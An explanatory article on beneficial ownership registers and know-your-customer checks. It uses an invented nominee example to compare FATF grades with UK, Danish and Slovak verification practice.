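# Beneficial ownership registers and know-your-customer rules as means of finding hidden company controllers

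## Beneficial owners, shell companies and the checks meant to reveal them

A beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever names appear on its papers. Governments have two main ways of finding that person. They require companies to report their beneficial owners to an official database, called a beneficial ownership register. Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, they also require banks and some other businesses to establish who their customers are, and when a customer is a company, the bank has to ask about the people behind it. Both requirements exist because criminals, corrupt officials and people under sanctions use companies to hold and move money without using their own names.

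The common standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering rules and evaluates countries against them. *Unmasking Control* (Berkhout and Fernando, 2022), the International Monetary Fund's guide to beneficial ownership, dates the FATF's requirements on the subject to 2003 and adds that countries have had considerable trouble implementing them. It is much harder to establish how often the rules reveal a hidden controller than to describe what they require.

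### How a company can act without showing who directs it

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and open a bank account in its own name. People have to sign on its behalf, but someone else may make its decisions.

In an invented example, Peter Lund holds all hundred shares of a company called Quayside Imports and is its only director. Anna Brandt put up the money, takes the profits, and pays Lund a monthly fee to follow the instructions she gives him by phone. When Quayside rents a warehouse, the landlord needs to know that Lund has authority to sign, and the company's papers show that he does. Its suppliers need to be paid, and its bank needs a payment order from someone with the right login. None of these transactions requires Brandt's name, and none involves forgery, because Lund is a real person with a genuine passport and the shares are in his name.

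Lund is the legal owner of Quayside, meaning the shares are registered in Lund's name. Brandt is its beneficial owner. In most small companies one person is both, but Lund is a nominee, someone who holds shares or a directorship on another's instructions. Using a nominee is lawful in most countries. Brandt becomes a hidden controller when a rule requires her name to be disclosed and it is missing.

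In October 2020 the chief executive of a California financial firm pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money transmitting business. According to the Justice Department, he had directed others to open accounts and move funds as nominees to hide his control. The case appears in *Corporate Transparency* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for the US Congress.

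A shell company has no independent operations, significant assets, ongoing business activities or employees. If Quayside really imports tiles and has staff in the warehouse, it is an operating business with a hidden controller. If the warehouse is empty and the company exists to receive and send money, it is a shell. A front company is a working business, such as a restaurant or salon, whose lawful takings serve as cover for criminal money. According to GAO, shells mostly hide the owner, while fronts mostly hide the source of the money.

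GAO's example of shell company abuse is a money launderer linked to the Sinaloa cartel who set up a series of shells in Wyoming to disguise the origin of about $16.5 million in drug cash. But shells also have plenty of lawful uses, such as holding an asset or acting as an intermediary in a deal, so the fact that a company is a shell is little evidence of wrongdoing.

### The two-part test

"Ultimately owns or controls" is too vague a phrase to use on a form, so the usual rule tests ownership and control separately, and a person who meets either test counts. The Corporate Transparency Act (CTA), the 2021 US statute that created a federal register, is typical. It defines a beneficial owner as any individual who owns or controls at least 25% of a company's ownership interests or exercises substantial control over it. A 2025 rule has since exempted almost all of the companies concerned from reporting.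 If five partners each held 20%, none would qualify by share, but whoever runs the firm would still count.

The ownership test covers more than registered shareholders. The American rule for banks, *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to anyone who owns 25% of the equity "directly or indirectly, through any contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship or otherwise". Lund holds his shares on an understanding with Brandt, so they count as hers under the rule, and she meets the ownership test even though no shares are in her name.

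The definitions differ on control. The CTA counts everyone with substantial control, while the bank rule requires only one such person, "a single individual with significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" the company, and gives a chief executive or a treasurer as examples. Suppose Quayside were slightly different, so that Lund truly owns the shares and keeps the profits, but Brandt has lent the company all its money and Lund follows her orders because she could call in the loan at any time. Brandt would no longer meet the ownership test, but she would probably still count under the CTA because of her control. On the bank's form, Lund could enter himself as both the owner and the one controlling individual, and it is not obvious that he would be lying.

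Every version of the test requires a human being to be identified. Berkhout and Fernando stress that a company or trust can never be a beneficial owner, so where companies own other companies, one has to follow the chain until it reaches a person. The American bank rule does allow some gaps on the ownership side. If a trust owns the 25% and the trustee is a law firm, for example, the bank need not find an individual there, but it must still obtain one person's name under control. The bank's records would therefore name a person even for a company whose decisions come from an AI system, which can now file forms and make payments with little supervision, and that person could well be someone like Peter Lund.

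### Where the controller's name may turn up

An ordinary company register usually doesn't show who ultimately controls a company. It holds what the FATF calls basic information, which includes the company's name, legal form, address and directors. Most American states collect the names of a corporation's officers or directors, but GAO found that only three states and the District of Columbia collect information on shareholders. In most states, a search for Quayside would show Lund as director but not who owns the company. A beneficial ownership register is meant to record the people who ultimately own or control a company. Since March 2022 the FATF standard has required countries to have either such a register or another mechanism that gives the authorities rapid access to the same information. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) is meant to help countries set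 one up.

The owner's name may also be in the files of a bank or another regulated firm. Customer due diligence (CDD), the full set of checks behind KYC, means identifying the customer and its beneficial owners and then monitoring the account. In many countries these duties extend to lawyers, accountants and company service providers, which form and administer companies for clients. But *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), a joint study by FATF and the Egmont Group, the international network of financial intelligence units, reported that 17% of the jurisdictions in one FATF survey placed no anti-money-laundering duties on any of these non-bank professions.

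The last place is an official investigation by police, prosecutors or a tax authority, who can demand records that no register holds. In Quayside's case these would be records of the calls between Brandt and Lund, and of the account that pays his monthly fee. Many of the cases that FATF and Egmont Group collected depended on information from banks. But an investigation starts from a suspicion, and if nobody suspects Quayside, nobody will request the phone records. Investigations are also slow. In its 2024 risk assessment, which GAO summarises, the US Treasury complained of the time and resources that investigators spend finding out who owns a company.

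### Recording, checking and acting

People who argue about whether transparency rules "work" often mean different things. They may mean that the true controller's name is on record somewhere, that someone checks the name, or that someone acts when it looks wrong. A country can do well on one of these and badly on the others, and a reform that improves one may not improve the rest.

The Quayside record is wrong from the start because it names Lund as the beneficial owner. Lund made that false claim, and everything else in the file is true.

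A declared owner can be checked for identity (does this person exist, and is this his passport?) and for status (is he in fact the owner?). In Berkhout and Fernando's definition, ownership information is accurate only when someone has verified both against reliable and independent sources. The American bank rule requires less. A bank must verify the identity of the person whom the customer names, but it may take the customer's word that this is the right person unless it knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on it. Under FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs*, guidance from the Treasury bureau that enforces the rule, a bank need not independently investigate who owns its customer, and it may accept a photocopy of an identity document. The same guidance bars customers from naming nominees or "straw men", but leaves it to them to comply. A bank that followed every step with Quayside would verify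 Peter Lund's identity but not whether he owned the company.

A bank clerk might notice that Lund calls someone else before he approves any payment, but she then has to decide what to do. She could ask him about it, refuse the business, or file a suspicious activity report, which is a bank's confidential notice to the authorities about a customer. She could also do nothing. The evidence on how often people report such suspicions is thin but discouraging. FATF and Egmont Group studied 106 cases of concealed ownership, and in most of them a professional such as a lawyer, an accountant or a company service provider had taken part. Only four of these professionals, fewer than a tenth, had identified and reported anything suspicious. Ignorance explains only part of this, because the analysts judged about half of the professionals complicit, and better checking would do little about them.

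### Why nobody can count hidden controllers directly

No one can directly measure what share of hidden controllers the checks find, because no one knows how many are never found. Suppose the authorities in some country expose a hundred hidden controllers in a year. The checks caught 80% of all hidden controllers if 25 others escaped, but only 1% if 9,900 did, and the hundred case files would look the same either way. A rise to two hundred the next year could mean better detection or more concealment. Anyone who quotes a success rate has therefore inferred it from other evidence. There are about five kinds of such evidence, and each misses something different.

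Official grading is the broadest form of assessment. FATF evaluations grade each country on, among other things, Immediate Outcome 5, which covers how well the country prevents the misuse of companies and trusts in practice and whether the authorities can get ownership information. The grades allow rough comparison between countries, but they are evaluators' judgements of a system and are not based on a count of missed controllers.

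Auditors study fewer places in more depth. For its 2026 report, GAO read the rules and forms, interviewed officials and looked closely at six states, which it says are not representative of the others. Audits like this are good at showing what information nobody collects, but they do not usually check whether the names in a register are accurate.

Test approaches come closest to supplying the missing figure, the number of suspicious customers, because the researchers create those customers themselves. Jason Sharman says in a Global Anticorruption Blog post, *Global Shell Games* (2014), that frustration with poor measurement drove him, Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson to try this method. They posed as 21 fictitious customers, some with obvious warning signs, and asked company service providers for shell companies. Their paper, also titled *Global Shell Games*, is based on more than 7,400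 e-mails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries. BYU News, from Nielson's university, reported that nearly half of the providers did not collect the identification that the law required. A second round followed in 2020–21. Findley (2022) compared the results of both rounds with a dataset of changes in the law to see whether new rules change what providers do, and found some correspondence in the initial results.

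Researchers have since tried the method on banks, but the results are harder to interpret. According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), not every bank replied, and a missing reply may mean a refusal or a neglected inbox. Of the replies that asked for further documents, about a third did not specify that these had to confirm the beneficial owner. Even if every firm asked for the owner's name, the e-mails would show little about whether it would notice that the name belonged to a nominee. One way round this is to compare methods. Nielson and Sharman (2022) do this for nominee services in *Signatures for Sale*, where they put their own test results next to the official evaluations.

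Enforcement cases give detail that other kinds of evidence lack, down to who signed what, but they include only people who got caught, which can bias the conclusions. In most of the FATF and Egmont Group cases, the beneficial owner kept some direct control of the scheme and also used intermediaries; very few relied on indirect control alone. Perhaps hidden owners generally behave this way, or perhaps those who keep direct control leave a trail and the others go undetected.

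Leaked files partly avoid this problem because they include people whom no authority was looking for. The best known are the Panama Papers of 2016, the Paradise Papers of 2017 and the Pandora Papers of 2021, which consist largely of the internal records of firms that set up offshore companies. They cover only those firms' clients, many of whom had broken no law, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate for companies in general. The owner's name in these files is also usually the one the client supplied, and a client who wanted to hide from the firm too could have supplied a nominee's name.

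## The FATF standard and how countries score on it

Many of the figures people quote about hidden ownership come from FATF's grades. In its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*, FATF (2022) counted 206 jurisdictions that had committed to its 40 Recommendations. The Recommendations are not law, so each government has to turn them into statutes and make the statutes work. FATF grades these two jobs separately.

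### What Recommendations 10, 24 and 25 require

Recommendation 10 requires countries to make banks and other financial firms carry out customer due diligence, including taking reasonable steps to verify who a company's beneficial owner is. A bank that cannot complete the checks has to consider reporting the customer to the authorities. Recommendation 22 puts similar duties on lawyers, accountants and company service providers.

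Until 2022, Recommendation 24, which covers companies, required governments to make sure that police, tax officials and other authorities could obtain adequate, accurate and timely information about a company's owners, but it let governments choose the method. *Who Is Behind the Wheel?* (Martini 2019), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International, examined the evaluations of 26 countries in detail. In most of them the authorities had only one source for an owner's name, usually a bank or another firm with customer files. This makes a company like Quayside Imports hard to investigate, because the investigator has to know which bank it uses, may need a court order to see the file, and may then find only the name that Peter Lund gave.

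In March 2022 FATF tightened the rule to require several sources of ownership information. Besides the register or an equally quick alternative, companies must hold information on their owners, and governments add whatever further measures they need. In *5th Round Methodology Revisions to R.24/R.25 and IO.5 on Beneficial Ownership* (2023), a draft of instructions to evaluators, FATF's secretariat proposed that banks' customer files count only as a supplement. Countries then could not call those files the "alternative" and carry on as before. The 2022 revision also bans new paper bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate, and requires more disclosure about nominees such as Lund.

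Recommendation 25 covers trusts, in which a trustee holds assets for the benefit of other people. Because a trust is not a company, an ordinary company register will not list it. Under FATF's February 2023 revision, authorities should be able to find out quickly, from someone other than the trustee, who is behind a trust and what it owns. The text lists sources that governments "should consider" using for this. FATF's secretariat noted in a draft of the revision that this phrase does not necessarily create a binding requirement, so governments have more discretion with trusts than with companies.

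### How evaluators arrive at a grade

A mutual evaluation is a peer review in which experts from several governments examine another country's system. FATF runs some of them, nine regional bodies run others by the same method, and the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank sometimes runs one. Assessors from six FATF members and a regional body spent three weeks in Canada in November 2025. They held over 80 sessions and interviewed about 700 people from government and business, according to *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026), a summary of the result by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

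The country's officials are responsible for showing the assessors that its system works, using statistics, case examples, risk assessments and records of penalties. FATF's members adopt the report at a plenary meeting, which can be months after the visit, and changes the country makes between the two hardly count.

The grades for law, which FATF calls technical compliance, cover each of the 40 Recommendations. A country is compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, depending on whether the shortcomings are absent, minor, moderate or major. The grades for results cover 11 goals called Immediate Outcomes, including Immediate Outcome 5, and have four levels:

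| Level | How far the country achieves the outcome | Improvements needed |
|---|---|---|
| High | To a very large extent | Minor |
| Substantial | To a large extent | Moderate |
| Moderate | To some extent | Major |
| Low | Not at all, or to a negligible extent | Fundamental |

FATF treats high and substantial as passes. A "moderate" is a worse mark than it sounds.

### The fourth round: half pass on law, a tenth in practice

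By the end of 2021, FATF and the regional bodies had graded 120 jurisdictions in the fourth round of evaluations. Of these, 52% had adequate law under Recommendations 24 and 25, but only 9% passed on Immediate Outcome 5 (16% of FATF members and 7% of other countries). Even fewer, 3%, passed on the outcome that covers checks by banks and other private firms, including the checks under Recommendation 10.

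Few countries lacked sources of information altogether. FATF's analysts read 59 of the reports and found that 68% of the jurisdictions already used more than one source for owners' names. Every country with a passing grade did so, but 84% of the countries that used several sources still got a low or moderate rating. The 2022 revision therefore required what most countries were already doing without much success, although it also specified more closely what the sources had to be. Part of the problem seems to have been that authorities failed to apply the penalties they had, which evaluators complained about in more than half of the reports.

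Martini's 2019 report, which counted the country assessments published since 2014, is the source of another widely cited set of figures. Of 83 countries, none scored high, eight (9.64%) scored substantial, and nearly half scored low. On the law, she found only Trinidad and Tobago fully compliant with Recommendation 24. Her count and FATF's later figure of 9% are not independent, since both draw on the same series of reports.

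*Beneficial ownership transparency is a pillar of anti-money laundering systems*, a 2021 analysis by the Basel Institute on Governance, gives the fullest breakdown. Of 112 jurisdictions, 49 scored low on effectiveness, 52 moderate, 11 substantial and none high. The institute converts the four levels into percentages, with zero for low and 33% for moderate, and gets an average effectiveness of 22%. This figure doesn't measure the share of hidden owners that countries find, because it is an average of ratings and the distance between one rating and the next is a convention.

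The gap between 52% and 9% is also hard to interpret because FATF compared grades of different ages. It updated the grades for law when countries improved their statutes, but kept the original grades for results. A country that passed a good law after its evaluation visit and then applied it well would therefore appear to have good law and poor practice. Nobody knows how much of the gap comes from this, though some of it must be real, given the complaints about penalties. The Basel Institute also found no strong correlation between the two kinds of grade, citing Iceland, which scored 83% for its law and zero for results.

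### What moved Italy's grade

FATF published Italy's fifth-round report in April 2026, after a visit in June and July 2025. *Italy's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026), FATF's summary of the strengths and weaknesses, credits Italy with a well-developed understanding of how criminals use companies. Mafia groups have long infiltrated businesses there, and the authorities know the pattern and have taken various measures against it. Italy received passing ratings for money laundering investigations and for asset recovery, having confiscated over €7 billion in the period under review.

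Italy had built a beneficial ownership register, but officials took it offline in October 2024 after company service providers and their trade associations challenged its legality in court. *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard* (Vedrenne, 2026) reports that even law enforcement lost access. Investigators had to rely on the ordinary business register and on case-by-case requests to banks and foreign authorities. The evaluators found the business register useful, but it held nothing on voting rights or other kinds of control. They also found that Italy penalized few companies for failing to file, and that the penalties were usually too weak to deter anyone.

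Italy received a moderate rating on Immediate Outcome 5. Its law was partially compliant with Recommendation 24 and largely compliant with Recommendation 25. FATF told Italy to restore access to the register or give authorities another quick way to get the information.

Italy had done better in the fourth round. In 2021 the Basel Institute listed it among only nine jurisdictions that scored above 50% on both law and results, which on its scale means a rating of "substantial" for Immediate Outcome 5. The Institute also noted that Italy had not yet set up a beneficial ownership register. By the time Italy failed in the next round, it had a register, but the register was suspended. Italian investigators could probably look up much the same information at both visits, and much of the drop may come from the stricter standard. Comparing a country's grades across the two rounds is therefore risky.

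### Fifth-round results so far

The new round began slowly. FATF published the first two reports in December 2025, and its members adopted the reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore at the February 2026 plenary (FATF, 2026).

Malaysia's 2025 report rated its law largely compliant with Recommendation 24, on companies, and compliant with Recommendation 25, on trusts, according to RegTech Analyst's *Malaysia clears key FATF hurdles in 2025 AML review*, which relays an analysis by the ratings firm Moody's. Both ratings had been partially compliant since the 2015 evaluation. Malaysia had introduced several changes, including amendments to its Companies Act, shortly before the evaluators arrived, so they could not yet fully assess how well some of the changes worked. They did see progress on ownership transparency, but the strongest evidence in Malaysia's favour is still its legislation.

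Austria received a high rating for effectiveness in April 2026, so the earlier finding that no country scores high is out of date. According to FATF's *Austria's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026), Austrian authorities get timely access to accurate information from several sources, mainly the beneficial ownership register, and many banks and other regulated firms also make adequate use of it. Austria's law was rated only largely compliant with Recommendations 24 and 25, so its rating for effectiveness is higher than its rating for law, which is unusual.

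Singapore received seven substantial grades and four moderate ones across the 11 outcomes, according to the Singapore news site Mothership (2026), so its grade on Immediate Outcome 5 must be substantial or moderate. Canada's report followed in September. Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) gives Canada six substantial grades, five moderate and none low, with its law only partially compliant on companies. McCarthy Tétrault lists beneficial ownership among the weaker grades, so Canada almost certainly got a moderate for it.

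FATF rated the United States low in December 2026, the same grade it gave in *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016). The 2026 grade comes from Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026), a blog post labelled as opinion that quotes the official report at some length. ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026), a newspaper account, confirms the main criticism, that companies formed in the United States and American owners no longer have to report to the federal register.

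FATF rated US law non-compliant with Recommendation 24 in 2016. FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) records the upgrade to largely compliant in March 2024. JD Supra, a legal news service, attributes the upgrade partly to the Corporate Transparency Act and partly to the rule that makes banks ask companies who owns them. About a year later, the Treasury exempted most of the companies that the Act was meant to cover, and in the 2026 evaluation the grade fell to partially compliant. Anyone who looked only at the legal grade in 2024 would have thought the problem largely solved.

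### Grades and detection

The grades do not count missed controllers, and a country can have a good grade for ownership information without strong investigations. Austria has the top grade for ownership information but only a moderate grade for investigating and prosecuting money laundering, and its authorities have difficulty detecting laundering that is not tied to offences such as fraud. FATF also found major shortcomings in how Austria supervises most non-financial firms, a group that includes the professionals who set up companies. The United States has a low grade for ownership information but a high or substantial grade on nine of the 11 outcomes, and FATF counts law enforcement and financial intelligence among its strengths. Pycraft quotes the assessors as finding that US authorities can identify beneficial owners in complex investigations, but that fragmented information keeps them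 from doing so systematically.

A hidden controller whom the police already suspect may therefore be more likely to be caught in the low-scoring country than in the high-scoring one. A good register ought to help find controllers whom nobody suspects, but it can do so only if the names in it are true. If Quayside Imports were Austrian and Lund had declared himself its beneficial owner, the authorities would get his name within minutes, which is what the evaluators were checking for. The register would still not include Anna Brandt's name. If Italy reopens its register, it will probably earn a better grade, but a company like Quayside could still file a false name there.

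Accuracy does count in the grading, since the standard requires information that is "adequate, accurate and up-to-date". But evaluators have no list of true owners to compare with the register, and they do nothing like the field experiments with fictitious customers. They depend on what officials and firms can show them, which is sometimes very little. Martini found that most countries do not systematically count the ownership requests they exchange with foreign authorities.

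The draft instructions for the fifth round limit how much a false register can hurt a country's legal grade. If information turns out to be inaccurate, the evaluator should record the fault under only one criterion of Recommendation 24. FATF's reason is sensible: it wants to avoid counting one fault several times. Australia and Mexico, which are themselves subject to evaluation, asked for more emphasis on the point. But for anyone trying to find a hidden controller, a false name is the worst fault a register can have, and missing deadlines or weak penalties matter mainly because they lead to false names.

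A low grade is probably better evidence than a high one. If FATF finds that nobody collects the names of a country's company owners, or that authorities cannot obtain them, a search for those names will fail. A high grade shows that a search will quickly return a name, but whether it is the controller's name depends on how the country verifies what companies file and how hard the controller has tried to hide.

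### The critics and FATF's reply

Martini blamed the poor results on the standard itself. She described the FATF rules as a long checklist that required countries to have ownership information without specifying how to get it. She argued that FATF should require registers, preferably public ones, with staff who check the entries. Her evidence was that countries with registers got better grades, but this may only reflect how evaluators grade, since they regard a register as an important step. FATF accepted part of her argument in 2022, when it required a register or an equivalent, but it did not make public access compulsory.

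The European Union offers a partial test of her explanation, because it had already imposed the precise rules that FATF lacked. Its directives required member states to set up registers and make the company registers public by January 2020. In 2021, according to the Basel Institute, three member states still had no register and six had not made theirs public. The institute concluded that vague rules could not be the whole problem, and predicted that average grades would fall if FATF made the standard stricter. Italy's result fits that prediction but Austria's does not, and too few reports have been published to say more.

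FATF puts more of the blame on governments. In its 2022 report, it says many of them take a "tick box" approach, passing laws without attending to results. It also credits evaluations with raising the share of countries with satisfactory laws across the 40 Recommendations from 36% in 2012 to 76%. That is a large change, but in legislation, which critics say the system is good at producing. Martini also refers readers to a deeper critique, published in 2014 by Terence Halliday, Michael Levi and Peter Reuter, which questions the assumptions behind the whole framework. FATF's main answer for the fifth round is to put more emphasis on results, but this does not really meet that kind of objection as long as assessors judge results without measuring how much concealment remains.

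To follow up on bad grades, FATF will now evaluate countries more often and give each one a list of key actions to complete within three years. For the United States, these include ending the exemption for American owners. The harsher sanction is the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, but poor ownership transparency does little to put a country on it. Under the fourth-round criteria, a country is reviewed for poor law if it fails at least half of the 40 Recommendations, or at least three of the six that FATF considers essential. The six include Recommendation 10 but not 24 or 25. A country is reviewed for poor results if it is rated low on at least six outcomes, or low or moderate on at least nine with at least two lows. It can do badly on Immediate Outcome 5 in successive rounds without coming near that threshold, as the United States now has.

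## Company registers and who verifies what is filed

Countries differ in whether and how they verify the owners that companies report to a register. For example, an otherwise accurate filing might falsely name Peter Lund, a real person, as the beneficial owner of Quayside Imports. In some countries, the registry publishes such a filing as it stands. In others, staff or software check that Lund exists, which would not expose the lie. Slovakia goes further for companies that do business with the state by requiring a lawyer or similar professional to identify the owner and sign for the answer, with the risk of a fine if it is wrong.

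### Self-declaration: the UK from 2016

In 2016 the UK opened the first fully public register of beneficial owners, whom British law calls people with significant control. The definition covers anyone who holds more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of its directors, or has significant influence or control in some other way. Companies House, the agency that runs the register, published whatever companies sent in.

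If Lund had formed Quayside through a company service provider, the money laundering rules would have required the provider to check him. Companies House handled 40% of incorporations itself but had no such duty, so anyone who wanted to avoid these checks could file directly. The register has held directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026).

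The best evidence on what companies filed under this system comes from the campaign group Global Witness, which worked with volunteer data scientists from DataKind UK to analyse the register as it stood on 1 March 2018. About 87% of companies named at least one owner. Most had simple ownership, with an average of 1.13 owners per company. The analysts then searched more than 10 million records for patterns that honest filers should rarely produce.

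| What the company filed | Companies | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that it has no beneficial owner | 335,010 | Five or more shareholders, none above 25% |
| A foreign company, from a country with no eligible stock exchange, as its controller | 10,150 | The filer misread the rule |
| An owner who also controls more than 100 other companies | Over 9,000 | A formation agent holding ready-made companies for sale |
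| A chain of owners that leads back to the company itself | 328 | A filing mistake, since circular shareholding is illegal |

Companies House asked for no evidence when a company claimed to have no owner. At addresses with more than 100 registered companies, an average of 3% of the companies made this claim, but at some addresses 99% did. At one business centre in Leeds, 95% of the 1,157 companies had no declared owner, and 761 of those had the same director, a man with two convictions for fraud and tax evasion. Many of his companies were dormant, so it isn't clear what they were for.

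Some false filings were probably accidents, but on the register they looked the same as deliberate lies. When Jeremy Hunt was the British health secretary, the first papers filed for his property company stated that it had no beneficial owner, although he and his wife each held more than 25%. His spokesman blamed an accountant's error.

PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest commercial lender, alleges that its former owners siphoned off about $1.7 billion through fraudulent loans, mostly to three UK companies, which they deny. In 2017 all three companies stated that they had no beneficial owner. In early 2018 two of them named a beneficial owner, a man with an address in Dnipro, where the bank has its headquarters. The filings don't establish whether he controls the companies.

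The audit could only find filings that looked odd. Lund has a plausible date of birth, owns one company and lives at an ordinary address, so Quayside would have passed every test that Global Witness ran. The totals are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of companies with hidden controllers, because some flagged companies had filed honestly and a careful liar would not have been flagged. In its May 2019 follow-up, *UK faces serious corruption and money laundering risks*, Global Witness counted 336,224 companies claiming to have no owner, almost the same number as before.

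Simply asking for a controller's name may still have put some people off. In June 2017 the rules were extended to Scottish limited partnerships, which had featured in several money laundering scandals. New registrations in the last quarter of that year were 80% below their peak at the end of 2015. Global Witness credits the rule, but registrations peaked 18 months before it took effect, and bad publicity may have caused some of the fall. Some people may also have switched to other kinds of company. Of the partnerships that remained, 35% stated that they had not yet finished identifying who controlled them.

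Self-declaration proves neither that the named person exists nor that he controls the company.

### Identity checks: the UK since November 2025

Since 18 November 2025, directors and people with significant control have had to prove their identity. Lund can do this online through GOV.UK One Login, the government's sign-in service, or through an authorised agent such as an accountant or company service provider. He then receives a personal code to enter once for each role he holds. According to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), the software compares his verified details with those on the register and refuses to link him to the role if, for instance, the dates of birth differ. Once the details match, the public register shows "Verified" next to his role.

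A reader of that blog post, who reviews companies for money laundering risk, asked whether the label could serve as proof of identity for a company's owner. The label is reasonable evidence of Lund's identity, but as evidence of his ownership it is no stronger than the statement he typed into the form, because no step of the procedure checks where Quayside's money came from or who gives the orders. Before the checks became mandatory, Andy King, the chief executive of Companies House, accurately described their aim as helping to make sure that the people behind companies "are who they say they are". But people can easily take "verified" beside "person with significant control" to mean that the control itself has been verified.

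The checks do help investigators. Before, the name filed for a suspicious company might have been invented, or a criminal might have used someone else's details. Now the name is more likely to belong to a living person whom the police can question. Lund, for example, knows who pays him.

The first-year figures mostly measure compliance, and none is a count of false owners. By November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their annual filing and 11.4% were on what Companies House calls a compliance or enforcement pathway, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). People had verified 12.18 million appointments, 85.55% of those due, which left about two million overdue. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) adds that the process led to more than 75,000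 corrections of personal data and found 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. The agency also said that better detection had stopped more than 4,200 suspicious filings.

The 90% does not measure the share of the problem solved. Verification takes an honest owner a few minutes, so honest owners are the most likely to do it, although plenty of late filers are merely disorganised. Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026), a report to Parliament, states that changes of director were 68% higher in the week before the checks began than at the same time in 2024, and changes of registered owner were 62% higher. It interprets the increases as a sign that people were reviewing their records. Some presumably were, but others may have replaced a false name with a true one, or an invented person with a real front man, and the totals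 would be the same in each case.

Penalties have been light so far. Courts convicted 131 defendants of failing to file the annual statement, with unverified identity as an aggravating factor, and fined them an average of about £250. The first three directors prosecuted over verification itself paid between £80 and £307, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). One of them was at fault only for letting an unverified colleague continue to act as a director. The law firm Brodies notes in *First Prosecutions For Failure To Complete ID Verification* (2026) that no action against an unverified owner had been publicised by early November 2026, and that an unverified director's acts for the company remain legally valid. Spotlight on Corruption obtained figures showing that 183,000 controlling shareholders were in default in May 2026.

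A company can also avoid the check on owners by naming another company as its controller, which British rules allow under certain conditions. These corporate controllers do not have to pass identity checks. Spotlight on Corruption lists their officers, along with limited partnerships and corporate directors, among the groups for which the government has set no date for identity checks.

Authorised agents are another weak point. By the end of March 2026 they had verified 783,000 people, about a fifth of the total, and Companies House had removed 56 agents and suspended 74. The report to Parliament lists "front directors" and complicit agents among the common forms of abuse. A front director can be a real person with a real passport, so he would pass even a perfect identity check. Agents who are not complicit also make mistakes. Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, found in 2025 that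 one man had registered a series of fake banks under the names of real ones, and that a legitimate incorporation agent had formed one of them for him. This was before identity checks became mandatory, but he did not need a false identity to register the banks.

If the British authorities find people like Brandt, it will probably be through investigation. In the year to March 2026, Companies House passed 231 cases to the Insolvency Service, which opened 19 investigations into illicit company activity. The register holds about 5.5 million companies. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, has begun studying whether the reforms are making the register more reliable.

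### Automatic cross-checks: Denmark

Denmark can do without most of this paperwork because every resident has a personal number in the civil registration system, which is connected to the Danish Business Authority's company register. When Lund enters his number, software compares his name and address with the state's records, and the filing fails immediately if he has invented or miscopied the number. When he later moves, his new address can reach the company register automatically, whereas a British record stays out of date until someone corrects it.

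Checking owners against the Danish civil register leaves less room for a corrupt agent than the British method, because no agent has to look at a passport. It works less well for foreign owners, who are often the ones investigators most want to trace. An owner who has never lived in Denmark has no entry in the register, so the authority has to rely on documents such as a copy of a passport.

For a resident, the cross-check proves that the person exists and lives where he claims to, but not that he controls the company, since no state database records who takes orders from whom. Some official data could provide indirect evidence. Denmark also registers legal shareholders, so software can flag a company whose majority shareholder is missing from the list of beneficial owners. At Quayside, however, Lund would be on both lists. Tax records might do better if they showed that the dividends ended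 up with Brandt, but she could take her profits as loan repayments or consultancy fees from some other firm, which a comparison of names would not detect.

### A professional who signs: Slovakia

Slovakia first tried a register for firms bidding for public contracts, which relied on what the companies themselves declared. Officials could not verify the entries, and penalties were small and often unenforceable. In February 2017 a new law replaced this register with the register of public sector partners. It covers companies that sell to the state or receive public money, and their suppliers above certain amounts.

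Quayside would come under it by selling tiles for a public hospital, for example. Lund could not register the company himself. He would have to hire an "authorised person", who must be a locally based attorney, notary, auditor, bank or tax adviser, according to Open Ownership's *Early impacts of public beneficial ownership registers*. In practice it is nearly always an attorney, who identifies the owner, then writes and signs a verification document. In one such document, the Bratislava law firm Vrba & Partners gives its own registration details, names the partner who acts for it, and declares who ultimately owns a facility management company.

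The Slovak verification document also has to explain how the attorney identified the beneficial owner. CEE Legal Matters' *Ultimate Beneficial Owner Registration in Slovakia* describes files for complicated groups that run to many pages and rely on dozens of other papers, such as shareholder lists, minutes of meetings, affidavits and opinions on foreign law. Because the verification document is public, anyone using the Slovak register can check the attorney's reasoning for errors, while users of the British register can see who is named but not the reasoning.

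If the filed information is false and a court cannot work out what benefit the company gained, the company can be fined €10,000 to €1 million and each member of its board €10,000 to €100,000, according to The Slovak Spectator (2018). The attorney guarantees payment of the board members' fine unless he can show that he acted with professional care. The company can also lose its registration, after which it can no longer trade with the state or receive public funds, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2019). This is probably the larger threat to a company that depends on public contracts.

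In Slovakia, anyone may challenge an entry before the registration court by presenting facts that give reason to doubt it. If the court opens a case, the company must prove that the registered owner is the true one, whereas in most countries an investigator would have to prove that someone else was in charge. Suppose a bookkeeper leaves Quayside on bad terms and tells the court that Lund phones Brandt before every payment. If the court opened a case, Quayside would have to prove that Brandt was not in charge.

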